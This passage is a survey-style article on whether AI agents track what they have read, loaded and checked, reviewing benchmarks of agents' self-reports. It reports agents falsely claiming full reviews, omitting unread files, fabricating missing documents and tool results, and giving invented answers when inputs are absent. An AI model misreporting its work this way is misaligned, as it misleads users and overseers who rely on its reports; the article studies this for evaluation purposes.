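# Epistemic self-localisation: whether AI agents can track what they have read, loaded and checked

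## What it means for an agent to know its own evidence

Epistemic self-localisation is the ability of an AI agent to track its own evidence: which files it has opened, which inputs it received, and which of its claims it has tested. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools such as a file reader or a command line, reading the results and choosing its next step. People use such agents to review code, search document collections and draft reports, sometimes for hours without supervision. The user often reads only the closing message and has to trust its account of the work.

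That account is often wrong. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) found that agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs on a set of file-review tasks, and that 80.4% of those incomplete runs ended in a report that claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. One hypothesis is that present agents do not reliably know what evidence they have, and that larger models alone may not fix this. Here, an agent "knows" its evidence if its statements and actions fit what it has seen, which does not imply that it is conscious.

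### One run, step by step

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide to the software behind its coding agent Claude Code, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The model cannot run anything itself, so it requests a run of the test suite. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the tests and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file, and the harness supplies them. After an edit and a second test run, all the tests pass. The model's last reply says only that the bug is fixed and the tests pass. Because this reply contains no tool request, the harness ends the run and delivers the reply to the user.

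The model takes part in this work through separate calls, although the work looks continuous. GitHub's documentation for its own coding agent specifies exactly one model call for each pass through the loop. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a memory-less function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a without changing the model's parameters, the numbers set in training.

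The harness provides this continuity. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that after each step, the harness of OpenAI's coding agent adds the tool request and its result to the earlier input and sends the whole list back, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. The list also includes the model's earlier reasoning, in an encrypted form that OpenAI's servers can read. The servers can reuse computation from the shared prefix, which saves money but gives the model no information beyond what the prefix already contains.

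Any memory of the run is therefore stored outside the model's parameters, partly in the files the agent has changed and partly in the transcript, the full log of messages, tool calls and results. When the model writes the final report, it works from its context, meaning all the text it can see at that step. In the auth.ts job the context holds the whole run, including the test output, which appears shortly before the model's statement that the tests pass. When a longer run approaches the context's maximum length, the harness replaces older history with a summary, a step engineers call compaction. An agent can also hand part of the job to a second agent, called a subagent, and Anthropic notes that only the subagent's final response comes back. In either case the model may have to describe work whose original record it cannot see.

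### Evidence state and the ways to get it wrong

Take the set D of items that a task depends on, which may include files, web pages, tool outputs and claims that need testing. The agent's evidence state after step t is a function that gives each of these items a status:

s_t : D → {unseen, named only, partly seen, seen, out of date, checked}

The transcript up to step t determines an item's status at that step. An item is unseen if nothing about it has appeared in the context, and named if only its name has appeared. It is partly seen if some of its contents have appeared, and seen if all of them have. It is out of date if it has changed since the agent saw or checked it. An item counts as checked only if the agent has run a test or other validation that could have shown the relevant claim to be wrong.

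The line between "named only" and the statuses above it follows the rule that Smyth and colleagues use for reading, which requires content to enter the context through a tool call. A filename, a path or the command requesting the file is not enough. For example, a harness can refuse a tool call, in which case the context contains the request and a rejection message but not the file's content.

Let r_t(x) be the status the agent reports for an item x, and a_t(x) the status the agent acts as if x has. A self-localisation error is a mismatch between either of these and s_t(x). For example, an agent may treat an unread file as read, or a read file as unread. If the report omits x, r_t(x) has no value. An omission is not a false statement about x, but a reader who asked for a complete review will probably assume that the agent saw x.

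Suppose a user asks whether every file in a folder sets the network timeout to 30 seconds. The folder has five files, all unseen at the start. The agent lists the folder, which makes all five "named only". It opens server.py, client.py and settings.yaml in full, and runs a test that fails if the server waits for anything other than 30 seconds. It also opens worker.py, but the tool returns only the first 400 of 900 lines, with a notice that it cut the rest. The agent then fetches the latest version of the project from a shared repository, and the output lists settings.yaml as the only file that changed. It never opens legacy.py.

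| File | What the transcript shows | Evidence state |
|---|---|---|
| server.py | Full contents, then a passing test of the timeout | Checked |
| client.py | Full contents | Seen |
| settings.yaml | Full contents, then notice of a later change | Out of date |
| worker.py | Lines 1 to 400 of 900 | Partly seen |
| legacy.py | Its name in a folder listing | Named only |

Suppose the agent reports, "I read all five files, and each sets the timeout to 30 seconds." For legacy.py this is an overclaim, because the transcript shows that the agent did not read it. For worker.py it is also an overclaim, at least on the definition above. Smyth and colleagues' benchmark would not flag it, because they use a deliberately lenient standard that counts a file as touched once a single line unique to it has appeared. The agent did read settings.yaml, but its claim about the timeout rests on a version that the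 project no longer uses.

The value may still be 30 seconds in all five files. The report would then describe the folder correctly but misstate the agent's evidence, and a user who checked only the answer would not discover the error.

An agent usually does less harm when it underestimates its evidence. If it reopens client.py when every line is already in its context, it wastes a step. If it says that it could not test the server, it raises a doubt that its own test had settled. An agent's reports can also be inconsistent with its actions. For example, it might sensibly reopen settings.yaml after the update and still claim that it had read everything.

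The definition relies on the transcript, which may not record every change to a file. If a colleague had edited client.py during the run and no message about the edit had reached the agent, the transcript would still support "seen". The agent would be wrong about the file but right about its own evidence. "Checked" is also harder to establish than the other labels, because a short program can count the lines the agent received, but deciding whether a test could have exposed the error takes some judgement.

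The name borrows from philosophical work on self-locating belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) begins with a story by John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to see to the sack only when he came to believe that he himself was making it. The encyclopedia likens this kind of ignorance to having a map without the "you are here" arrow, and adds that the location need not be a place or a time. An agent can likewise have a complete map of a project, and even a log recording that some agent opened four of its five files, and still fail to apply that log to the run it is in. Philosophers disagree about whether self-locating beliefs form a category of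 their own, but the answer does not affect anything about evidence states. "Epistemic self-localisation" itself appears to have no established source and is best taken as a label. The shorter term "self-localization" is already used in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) to mean a model's search for the first wrong step in its own chain of reasoning.

### Three claims inside the hypothesis

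The hypothesis that agents lack a dependable grasp of their evidence combines three separate claims. The first is that agents' reports of what they have read, loaded and checked are unreliable, which anyone with the transcripts can test by checking the reports against them. The second is that the model has no usable internal record of these things. The third is a prediction that larger models trained with more data and computing power will not fix the problem.

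Because the model keeps nothing between calls, it would have to work out the internal record afresh from the context during each call, rather than retrieve it from stored memory.

The accuracy of a model's reports does not prove whether this record exists. Inaccurate reports have several possible explanations. For example, a model might track its reading well but misreport it because training rewarded reports that look complete. A model could also report accurately without the record if a harness pasted an up-to-date list of opened files into the context just before the report, since it would only have to copy the list.

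The forecast is just as loosely connected to the other claims. Today's models could lack the record and larger ones acquire it. Or models could already have the record but still report badly at every size, because whatever pushes them towards complete-looking reports doesn't weaken with scale. Figures like the 67.9% and 80.4% above are strong evidence for the claim about behaviour, but on their own they provide little evidence about the other two claims.

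### Information that a system contains, uses and can assess

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) draws a distinction that helps clarify what "usable" means in the claim about an internal record. The paper is about agents that hold on to a conclusion while judging that they have no justification for it. A system contains information if someone who examined its internal states could in principle recover that information. It uses information that shapes which conclusions it reaches and which it keeps under challenge. Information is available to the system's self-assessment if it shapes the system's judgments about whether its conclusions are justified. Agolli argues that information can shape a language model's conclusions without shaping these judgments, whereas we tend to assume that whatever guides a person's conclusions can also inform their assessment of them.

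Orgad and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict, from a model's internal states, whether its answer was correct. For one model and one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74, so its internal states contained more information about its errors than its reports did. Kumaran and colleagues studied how a model uses its confidence, which they measured by the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. That confidence predicted whether the model would change its answer after receiving contrary advice, with a sharp threshold between changing the answer and keeping it.

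Models' ability to report on their own internal states looks weaker. Lindsey planted known concepts in models' internal states and then asked the models about those states; the best of them succeeded in about 20% of trials under the most favourable conditions. Even that figure now seems to overstate introspection. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran such experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy", with other factors accounting for much of what had looked like access to internal states. Shiller leaves the question open because the models most likely to have the ability are closed to outside researchers.

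These experiments concern correct and incorrect answers, and none tested whether a model can tell a file it has read from one it has not. On a related point, Agolli says the findings make the separation plausible but do not show that any current system has it in the form the argument needs. The classifiers also transfer poorly from one set of questions to another.

The distinction still applies to the folder of five files. The model would contain the status of legacy.py if a classifier could tell, from its internal states as it writes the report, that it never received the file's contents. It would use that status if its behaviour depended on it, for instance if it were more likely to open legacy.py than to reopen client.py. The status would be available to its self-assessment if its statement about what it had read would have been different had it opened the file. Experiments could find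 that the first two conditions hold and the third does not. The agent's case differs from Agolli's in a helpful way, because in a short run the context records every tool call. The input is then complete, so a false report must come from what the model does with it. After compaction, the information may be gone.

A made-up example in Agolli shows why the difference matters for repairing a false self-assessment. An agent has reached 1,000 conclusions, each of which has drawn a warning that the reasoning behind it is faulty. The warnings are right nine times in ten, so 900 conclusions are badly founded and 100 are well founded. The agent has an internal signal that is present in 95 of the 100 well-founded cases and 45 of the 900 badly founded ones. Keeping a well-founded conclusion earns one point, keeping a badly founded one loses one, and giving one up scores nothing. An agent that gives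 up everything scores 0, one that keeps everything scores −800, and one that follows the signal keeps 140 conclusions and scores 95 − 45 = 50. If the agent's self-assessment cannot use the signal and relies only on how often the warnings are right, it will reject all 140, and a rule that made the agent obey it would lose the 50 points. Rewarding agreement between self-assessment and behaviour is no safer, since either one can get worse until it matches the other. The same risk presumably applies to an agent that reopens the right files but misdescribes what it has read. Training for consistency alone could leave the description wrong and make the agent worse at choosing which files to reopen.

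### Neighbouring abilities

Smyth and colleagues distinguish hallucinations from overclaims by what each is checked against. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that conflicts with the model's input or with facts about the world, while an overclaim is a false self-report that conflicts with the agent's own tool records. An agent that opens client.py and then misquotes the timeout has hallucinated, though it is right that it read the file. It overclaims if it says it read legacy.py when it only guessed the contents, even if the guess is correct.

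Calibration is another related ability, but it doesn't show whether an agent has checked something. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence, and models have some skill at this on general knowledge questions. The interim research report *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* finds that recent frontier models can assess their confidence in their own knowledge and make decisions based on it. But an agent could be 95% sure that the value in legacy.py is 30 seconds because every file it opened has that value, and be perfectly calibrated without having opened legacy.py. If anything, this justified confidence makes the agent more likely to skip the file. Source monitoring is closer to the subject. It is the ability to tell whether content came from a file, the user, the model's own earlier output or its training, and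 an agent that mixes these up will also misjudge what it has read.

Researchers also study whether models can tell a test from real use, and whether they know which model they are. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models to name themselves without the standing instructions that normally tell them. The models identified their family but not their version or tier. Their input did not contain the answer. A model also has to guess from cues whether it is being tested, unless someone has told it. An agent at the end of a short file review does not have to guess which files it opened, because its context lists them all.

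## Knowing what has been read and what never arrived

An agent can lack evidence because it never opened an available file, or because it requested something and received an error, the wrong content or nothing. Researchers have measured both problems by comparing agents' reports with what happened in the run. The case of unopened files is easier to interpret because nothing prevented the agent from reading them.

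### How OverclaimBench measures reading

Smyth and colleagues took their figures from OverclaimBench, a benchmark they built from five review jobs. Each job is to write a one-page brief based on a large set of files. The researchers planted one to four serious defects in each set.

| Job | What the agent must do | Files scored | Planted defects | Share of the smallest context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
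| Security audit | Describe a billing service's main security risks | 100 | 4 | 3.5% |
| Infrastructure review | Say what to fix first in a cloud configuration | 100 | 1 | 10.7% |
| Release check | Decide whether a payments service is ready to release | 221 | 4 | 20.0% |
| Proof review | Decide whether a set of mathematical proofs is ready to sign off | 240 | 3 | 76.2% |
| Sprint planning | Choose a software team's next batch of work from its backlog | 519 | 3 | 26.7% |

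The last column compares the total size of each job's files with the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models, which holds 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Every job fits, so a lack of room does not explain why an agent using one of these models leaves a file unopened. The researchers could not rule out that context limits affected the four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

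The proprietary models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and each ran in its own company's coding harness. The open-weight models all ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts contained no pressure to cheat and included a request to describe how the agent had scoped its review. An agent that does not mention a gap has therefore not fully answered the prompt.

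Under the lenient standard, a program counts a file as touched if the tool output contains at least one line that appears in no other file. This includes files a subagent read, but not files that were compiled without being displayed.

In one proof review, GPT-5.6-sol received 57% of the lines and reported that it had read all 240 proofs. The run counted as complete because the model had received at least one line of every proof. By a stricter standard, which requires every line the program could measure, only 19.3% of all runs were complete.

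When a run leaves a file untouched, a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, classifies the report. It receives the agent's final message, any saved report and the list of touched and untouched files, but not the transcript. The label is "explicit overclaim" if the agent claims to have fully read a file it never touched and no caveat covers the gap. It is "admission" if the agent discloses incomplete reading, and "omission" if the agent neither discloses the gap nor falsely claims full reading.

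To test the judge's consistency, the researchers had it assess each incomplete run eight times. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were over whether a report was an overclaim or an omission, so they barely affect the combined share of misleading reports. A consistent judge can still be wrong, but the paper quotes the agents' own words from 17 runs, so readers can easily check those labels.

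### What the agents reported

Agents touched every file in 366 of the 1,140 runs. In the other 774, they explicitly claimed a complete review 409 times (52.8%), did not mention the gap 213 times (27.5%) and admitted it 152 times (19.6%).

In the most extreme of the published overclaims, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs in a review and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Omissions are harder to spot. In a release check, GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but did not mention that it had left 85 of them unopened. A reader would probably assume that it had read them all.

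Two runs by Claude Opus 5 on the release check covered about the same amount of the code, but only the second reported its reading accurately. In the first, the agent opened 175 of the 221 files and reported that it had read every file, "not a sample". In the second, it opened 167 and reported that it had read about 100 in full and searched the remaining 120 or so for particular problems. The 54 files it never opened were all in the groups it said it had searched.

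The same model made an even more detailed admission in its proof review. It reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, broke that number down by folder and named 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap. The transcript shows that it had opened all 74. A model could hardly produce this account without using the record of its reading in some way, which counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis, that agents have no usable grasp of what they have read. But Smyth and colleagues chose their examples for clarity, so the examples show that accurate accounts are possible, not how common they are.

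Across the whole benchmark, how often agents claimed a complete review hardly varied with how much they had read. Agents that had received less than a tenth of the lines made the claim about as often as agents that had received nearly all of them. If agents based the claim on what they had read, it should be rarer when more was left unread. The comparison mixes different jobs and models, so it is only a rough test, but it suggests that agents often describe their coverage without checking what they received.

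Models also differed in how they misled. In its 61 incomplete runs, Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap 25 times and claimed a complete review 36 times, and it never left the gap unmentioned. Grok-4.6 had 54 omissions and 8 explicit overclaims in 82 incomplete runs. A benchmark that counted only false statements would put Grok-4.6's rate at 9.8% and make it look like the most honest model in the group, but with omissions included, 75.6% of its incomplete runs were misleading. The combined rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Using a more capable model from the same family or adding subagents did not reliably lower it.

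### What a reader can infer when no gap is mentioned

A user who receives a report with no stated gap wants to know how likely it is that the agent opened everything. Let c be the share of runs that are complete, and m the share of incomplete runs whose report discloses no gap. If complete runs never disclose a gap, the probability that such a report comes from a complete run is

c / (c + (1 − c)m).

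On OverclaimBench, 32.1% of runs were complete, and 80.4% of the incomplete runs produced reports that stated no gap. Of the 988 reports that stated no gap, 366 (37%) came from complete runs. A user who knew the base rate could have put the chance of a complete run at 32% before reading the report, so the absence of a stated gap adds only five percentage points.

An explicit claim of completeness is not much better evidence that a run was complete. Smyth and colleagues do not count how many of the 366 complete runs made such a claim, but even if all 366 did, they would account for only 47% of the 775 explicit claims. The share of reports without a disclosed gap that came from complete runs varies widely among the twelve models. It was highest for Claude Fable 5, at 47 of 87 (54%), compared with 18 of 92 (20%) for GPT-5.6-terra and none of 34 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

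Assuming that complete runs disclose no gap makes the agents look slightly better. An agent that opened every file but received only half the lines might well report a partial reading, and each such report would lower the 37% figure.

These probabilities depend heavily on how hard the job is. Suppose agents finish 90 of 100 easier jobs, and their reports on unfinished jobs are misleading as often as on OverclaimBench. About eight of the ten unfinished jobs would then end in a report that states no gap, and 90 of 98 such reports (92%) would come from complete runs. A user could rightly trust most of these reports, but almost entirely because the jobs were easy. Reports become informative in their own right only if m falls, meaning that agents that skip files usually admit it.

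### Defects the agents missed

An agent could skip files without harming the user if those files held nothing important. The planted defects test whether the skipped files mattered. Before running any agents, Smyth and colleagues recorded every line needed to identify each defect. They also confirmed that a model reviewing only the relevant files reported the defect, and that it reported nothing when they repaired the defect or withheld a file needed to establish it. A separate judge then decided whether each agent's report identified each defect.

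| Reading and report | Runs | Chances to report a defect | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 1,055 | 342 (32.4%) |
| Incomplete, claimed a full review | 409 | 1,237 | 720 (58.2%) |
| Incomplete, gap left out | 213 | 650 | 273 (42.0%) |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 152 | 478 | 367 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, but their users knew the review was unfinished. Across all reports that disclosed no gap, agents missed 1,335 of 2,942 defects, or 45%.

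The comparison does not isolate the effect of skipping files, because jobs differ in how easy their defects are to find and the mix of reports also varies between jobs. For example, admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were generally harder to detect.

A more direct measure is whether the agent received every line needed to identify a defect. When it did, agents reported the defect 83.2% of the time. When some or all of the lines were missing, they reported it 1.8% of the time, so they could almost never guess a defect from the surrounding files. Combined with the overall number of misses, these rates imply that agents received the full evidence in about 59% of cases, and that at least some evidence was missing for about four-fifths of the defects they missed.

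In the remaining fifth, the agent had received the evidence but still did not report the defect. To investigate this, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form, without mentioning the change. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory, but they present this as an interpretation, not an established mechanism. If they are right, the model correctly registered that it had received the file but misjudged its contents.

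### How far the OverclaimBench figures carry

The main limitation is the choice of jobs. There are only five, and repeating each one 20 times does not make up for the lack of variety. The researchers also gave the jobs large collections, nested folders and defects spread over several files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour they wanted to study. They warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general. This warning matters most for the share of runs that left a file untouched, which was 67.9% but would surely be lower for a folder of five files. The share of incomplete runs that misled the user may depend less on the size of the job, but five jobs are too few to establish this.

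Smyth and colleagues developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or Anthropic's models generally. The company that hosts an open-weight model can also affect the results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61% of defects when one provider ran it and 42% when another did, so its pooled figure combines results from different providers.

Agents may also behave differently if they suspect a test. To make the runs resemble ordinary work, the researchers used neutral prompts and did not question the agents afterwards. If agents overclaim more when they believe nobody is watching, the true rates are higher than the measured ones. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the study, because the researchers share the files only with vetted groups to keep the defects out of future models' training data.

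The individual contradictions still hold. When an agent reports reading 240 proofs but its transcript contains text from only one, the report is wrong, whatever the agent suspected about its situation.

### When a file cannot be opened or does not exist

Unlike OverclaimBench, whose tasks agents can finish, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives agents tasks they cannot finish. Its 200 tasks, in fields such as medicine, law and economics, require an agent to answer a question from a file or to download a document and then use it. The researchers sabotage each task in one of five ways and record whether the agent tells the user about the problem.

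The definition of "agentic upward deception" compares two judgements of the same run. Let Φ(x, g) equal 1 if a task with goal g looks successful from x, and 0 if it does not. Agentic upward deception occurs when Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g), where R is the final report and τ is the full history of the run. This means the task looks successful from the report but not from the history. The definition does not require any intention to deceive.

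| What goes wrong | What the agent leaves out | Average over 11 models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool does not work | That it could not open the file | 62.5% | 27.5% and 97.5% |
| The file opens but lacks the needed information | That the file was insufficient | 76.4% | 55% and 90% |
| The file cannot be read, but a similarly named one can | That it used the other file | 53.6% | 2.5% and 90% |
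| The agent has no download tool | That the download failed | 72.0% | 30% and 97.5% |
| The document does not exist online | That it did not obtain the document | about 60% | 0% and 82.5% |

Some agents wrote the missing document themselves, saving an invented medical record or policy report under the requested filename and then analysing it as if they had downloaded it. This happened in about 22% of the tasks without a download tool and 45% of those with a non-existent document. Guo and colleagues counted a file as fabricated only if neither the file nor the agent's reply hinted that it was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote such files but almost always labelled them as synthetic, so its fabrication rates were 5% and 0%.

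If an agent writes a made-up version of a file that never arrived and then opens it, the transcript shows a successful read of a file with the right name. Only the earlier step, in which the agent wrote the file, shows that nothing came from outside, so in a simple log of opened files the read would look normal.

In several of the published runs, the agent had clear information in its context that the evidence was missing. In one, the agent's own code searched for a drug dose and printed that it had found none, but the agent then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. The researchers picked these runs as illustrations, so the runs do not show how often the absence appears so plainly in an agent's output.

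The wording of the request greatly affected how often the models reported failures. Many of the tasks required a fixed answer format, such as one option from a list, which leaves little room to report a broken tool. When the researchers removed this requirement for three of the models, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. In a separate test, they told the same models not to guess and to report anything unusual, which lowered the rates from 64–83% to 25–50%. Agents can evidently report many of these failures when the request allows it, although a substantial share went unreported even under direct instructions.

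All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, and several are far behind current ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's agents. GPT-5 also graded all the reports, including its own. The tests are still useful because they score different kinds of missing input separately. GPT-5, for instance, reported every non-existent document but failed to report 72.5% of the downloads it had no tool to make.

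### How a harness can produce an invented result

In the tests above, a tool fails and the agent receives an error message. An agent can also report a result from a tool that never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found this behaviour in 11 of 13 models and traced most of it to a rule in the harness.

The models worked with simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. Suppose a user asks for the temperature in London and the model writes a request to the weather tool. A well-designed harness would stop the model there and run the tool. Gurram's harness lets the model continue the same response and write a final answer with a predicted temperature. When the harness then processes the whole response, it gives priority to the final answer, discards the tool request and ends the run, so the user receives a temperature that didn't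 come from the weather tool.

No tool ran in 469 of the proprietary models' runs, and in 462 of those the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same response. Some of these answers were refusals or empty placeholders, which Gurram did not count as fabrication.

The share of runs with a fabricated result ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open-weight model. These are probably underestimates. Gurram identified fabrications with fixed rules, which caught only 66.3% of the cases a judge model identified, though the judge agreed with 96.4% of the rules' flags. Human labels are not yet available.

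The rates depend on both the model and the harness. GPT-4o ran under the same faulty rule and fabricated nothing in 50 runs. The interface also changes how often a model uses its tools. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with native function calling, in which the model requests tools in a structured form that the software recognises. Gurram concludes that the rates describe models in this harness, not models in general. A pilot with four OpenAI models suggests that the simulated tools do not explain the results. On 320 pairs of tasks, the models answered confidently without a successful tool call 13.8% of the time with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

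The harness can easily prevent this failure by stopping the model after each tool request, or by rejecting a final answer that follows a request the harness has not yet carried out. Claude Code's loop ends a run only when the model's reply contains no tool request, so this failure should not arise there. Not every false report is evidence about a model's self-knowledge. Gurram's harness never called the model again after the request, so the model had no chance to notice that the result was missing.

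Fabrication can also make an unreliable agent look robust. Gurram corrupted some tool requests after the model had written them but before the tool ran, for example by changing London to Manchester. Gemini 2.0 Flash executed almost no tools, so there was rarely a request to corrupt, but an earlier analysis of the same data had concluded that it "rejected" 95% of the corrupted requests. On 306 runs without any corruption, a program that compared the model's answers with the tools' true output rated it 5.6% correct. A common scoring method, which checks for words shared with a reference text, rated it 63.4% correct because its invented answers mentioned the right city or event.

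The corrupted requests also test a different failure, in which the agent receives something other than what it asked for. The agent's request in the context still names London, and only the returned result could reveal the switch. Gurram examined 376 pairs of runs in which the corrupted run's tool calls executed without errors. Models had solved 277 of these tasks when nobody interfered, and with the corrupted request they failed 186 of them, or 67%. It was rare for a model to notice the mismatch and repeat the call. An agent will make this mistake if it tracks its evidence by remembering what it requested, without comparing that with what came back.

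### Questions about images that are not there

In Guo and colleagues' tests, the agent can notice the error messages. A missing input is harder to detect when no error message appears. OpenAI tests this by removing every image from the prompts in CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and measuring how often the model answers as if it had the chart. The model runs no tools and has no file to open, so the only correct response is to say that the image is missing.

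According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the reasoning model o3 gave confident answers about non-existent images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for its successor GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the training behind this improvement. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In some tasks, important content had been removed from the request, and in others, tools returned errors. The missing-image test closely resembles this training, so the 9% figure does not show how often GPT-5 gives confident answers when other kinds of input are missing.

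The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later for GPT-5.2, splits the test by whether the question imposes a strict output format. Its table also includes a test in which the model must browse the web but every browsing call returns an error.

| Share of responses classed as deceptive | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
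| Missing image, format not separated | 87% | 9% | – | – |
| Missing image, strict format | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient format | – | – | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |

OpenAI attributes the rise partly to instructions such as "Only output an integer". GPT-5.2 prioritised following the format, which left it no way to say that the image was missing. This fits the effect of answer formats that Guo and colleagues found, but it cannot be the full explanation, because the rate also rose by 20 percentage points under lenient formats, and GPT-5.1 had answered as often under lenient formats as under strict ones.

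Over the same period, the rate with broken browsing tools barely changed. A model can therefore get worse at reporting a missing image while still reporting a failed tool about as well as before, so a good score on one kind of missing input is weak evidence about another. One plausible reason for the difference is that a failed tool leaves an error message in the context and a removed image leaves nothing, but the tests differ in other ways and OpenAI does not test this explanation.

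Averages over ordinary use can hide such a failure. In OpenAI's sample of real ChatGPT traffic, the share of deceptive responses fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2, while the missing-image failure rate rose to 88.8% under strict formats. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates deception from conversations that resemble ordinary traffic, and its baseline safety evaluations include no missing-image figure. A low deception rate in those conversations would not show that the problem found in GPT-5.2 had gone away, because most ordinary conversations do not involve a missing image.

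## Telling where content came from and what is missing

By the end of a run, an agent's context holds the user's request, file contents, error messages and the agent's own notes, all in one long text. If the agent mistakes its own guess about a file for the file's contents, it will report reading something it never read. The agent also has to notice when a file's contents are missing from the context, which is harder than recognising contents that are there.

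### How the input marks each source

A language model receives the user's messages, tool results and its own earlier output as one sequence of tokens. The software around the model, called the harness, builds this sequence according to formatting rules called a chat template. The template puts special marker tokens at the start and end of every message, and writes a role name such as "user", "assistant" or "tool" after the opening marker. When an agent opens a file, the text usually arrives in a message with the tool role. Google's Gemma 3 models have no tool role, so the harness has to deliver the file under another role.

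Text inside a message cannot contain a real marker, because the software breaks any imitation into ordinary tokens. A model could therefore identify the source of any passage by going back to the nearest opening marker and reading the role name after it. But it has to learn what the markers mean, and other cues in its training data point to the same answer. Short instructions mostly come from users and structured data mostly from tools, so a model can get nearly every training example right by judging the style. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, found that current models do rely partly on content and style.

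Training can easily teach a model such a substitute. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3-8B, to follow the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and to treat the user's message as data. When they swapped the contents of the two messages, the model's output barely changed, because it had learned which kinds of task tend to be instructions. Extra training examples weakened that habit, but the model also relied on position, treating whatever came near the start as the instruction. In one test, a few general sentences before the key instruction cut its performance from 100% to below 50%.

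A role marker also identifies only the last step by which a text reached the model. A web page that repeats a rumour has the same tool role as the original document. *LaunderBench* (2026) found that some models distinguished first-hand from relayed reports perfectly, while others treated relayed reports as first-hand.

The source a claim is labelled with affects how readily a model criticises it. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a wrong statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own earlier reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other runs they added a copy labelled as a user's message, a calculator's result or an entry in the system's memory. Llama 3.3 70B never pointed out the arithmetic error when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning. It pointed out the error in 87% of problems when the copy was labelled as a memory entry,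 but in only 3% when it was labelled as a calculator's result. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, the most effective label raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. In the other two, no label made a statistically significant difference.

Part of this rise may have little to do with the role, because only the relabelled runs repeat the error close to the audit request. When Chen and colleagues marked off the repeated error with brackets or tags that named no role, Qwen2.5-72B already flagged more errors, and naming the role increased the number further. The models also often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, so the rate at which they flagged errors understates how often they could detect them.

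### Recognising messages as one's own

A more direct test is to ask a model who wrote a message. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, gave 25 open-weight models the same text as an assistant, user or system message, so any difference in the answers had to come from the role. Seven models recognised text in the assistant role as their own. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 for messages in the assistant role and at most 0.07 for messages in the other roles.

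Li and colleagues also compared the models' internal states. In 13 of the 25 models, the assistant version of a message differed from the user and system versions, which resembled each other. All seven models that recognised their messages were among the 13. When the researchers edited this difference out of six of them, the rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or less.

The other six of the 13 carried the internal difference but did not recognise their own messages when asked. This is an example of Agolli's distinction between information that a system contains and information available to its self-assessment. A model that answers wrongly about authorship may therefore still have a record of it. Size explained little of the pattern. Two models with 9 billion parameters had the difference at every layer, while five with 27 to 36 billion lacked it.

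The models had not necessarily written the text that appeared in their role, so the experiment tests whether a model can read the label on a message in a short conversation. In an agent's run, the relevant message may be many turns back, among dozens of others.

### Reality monitoring after a delay

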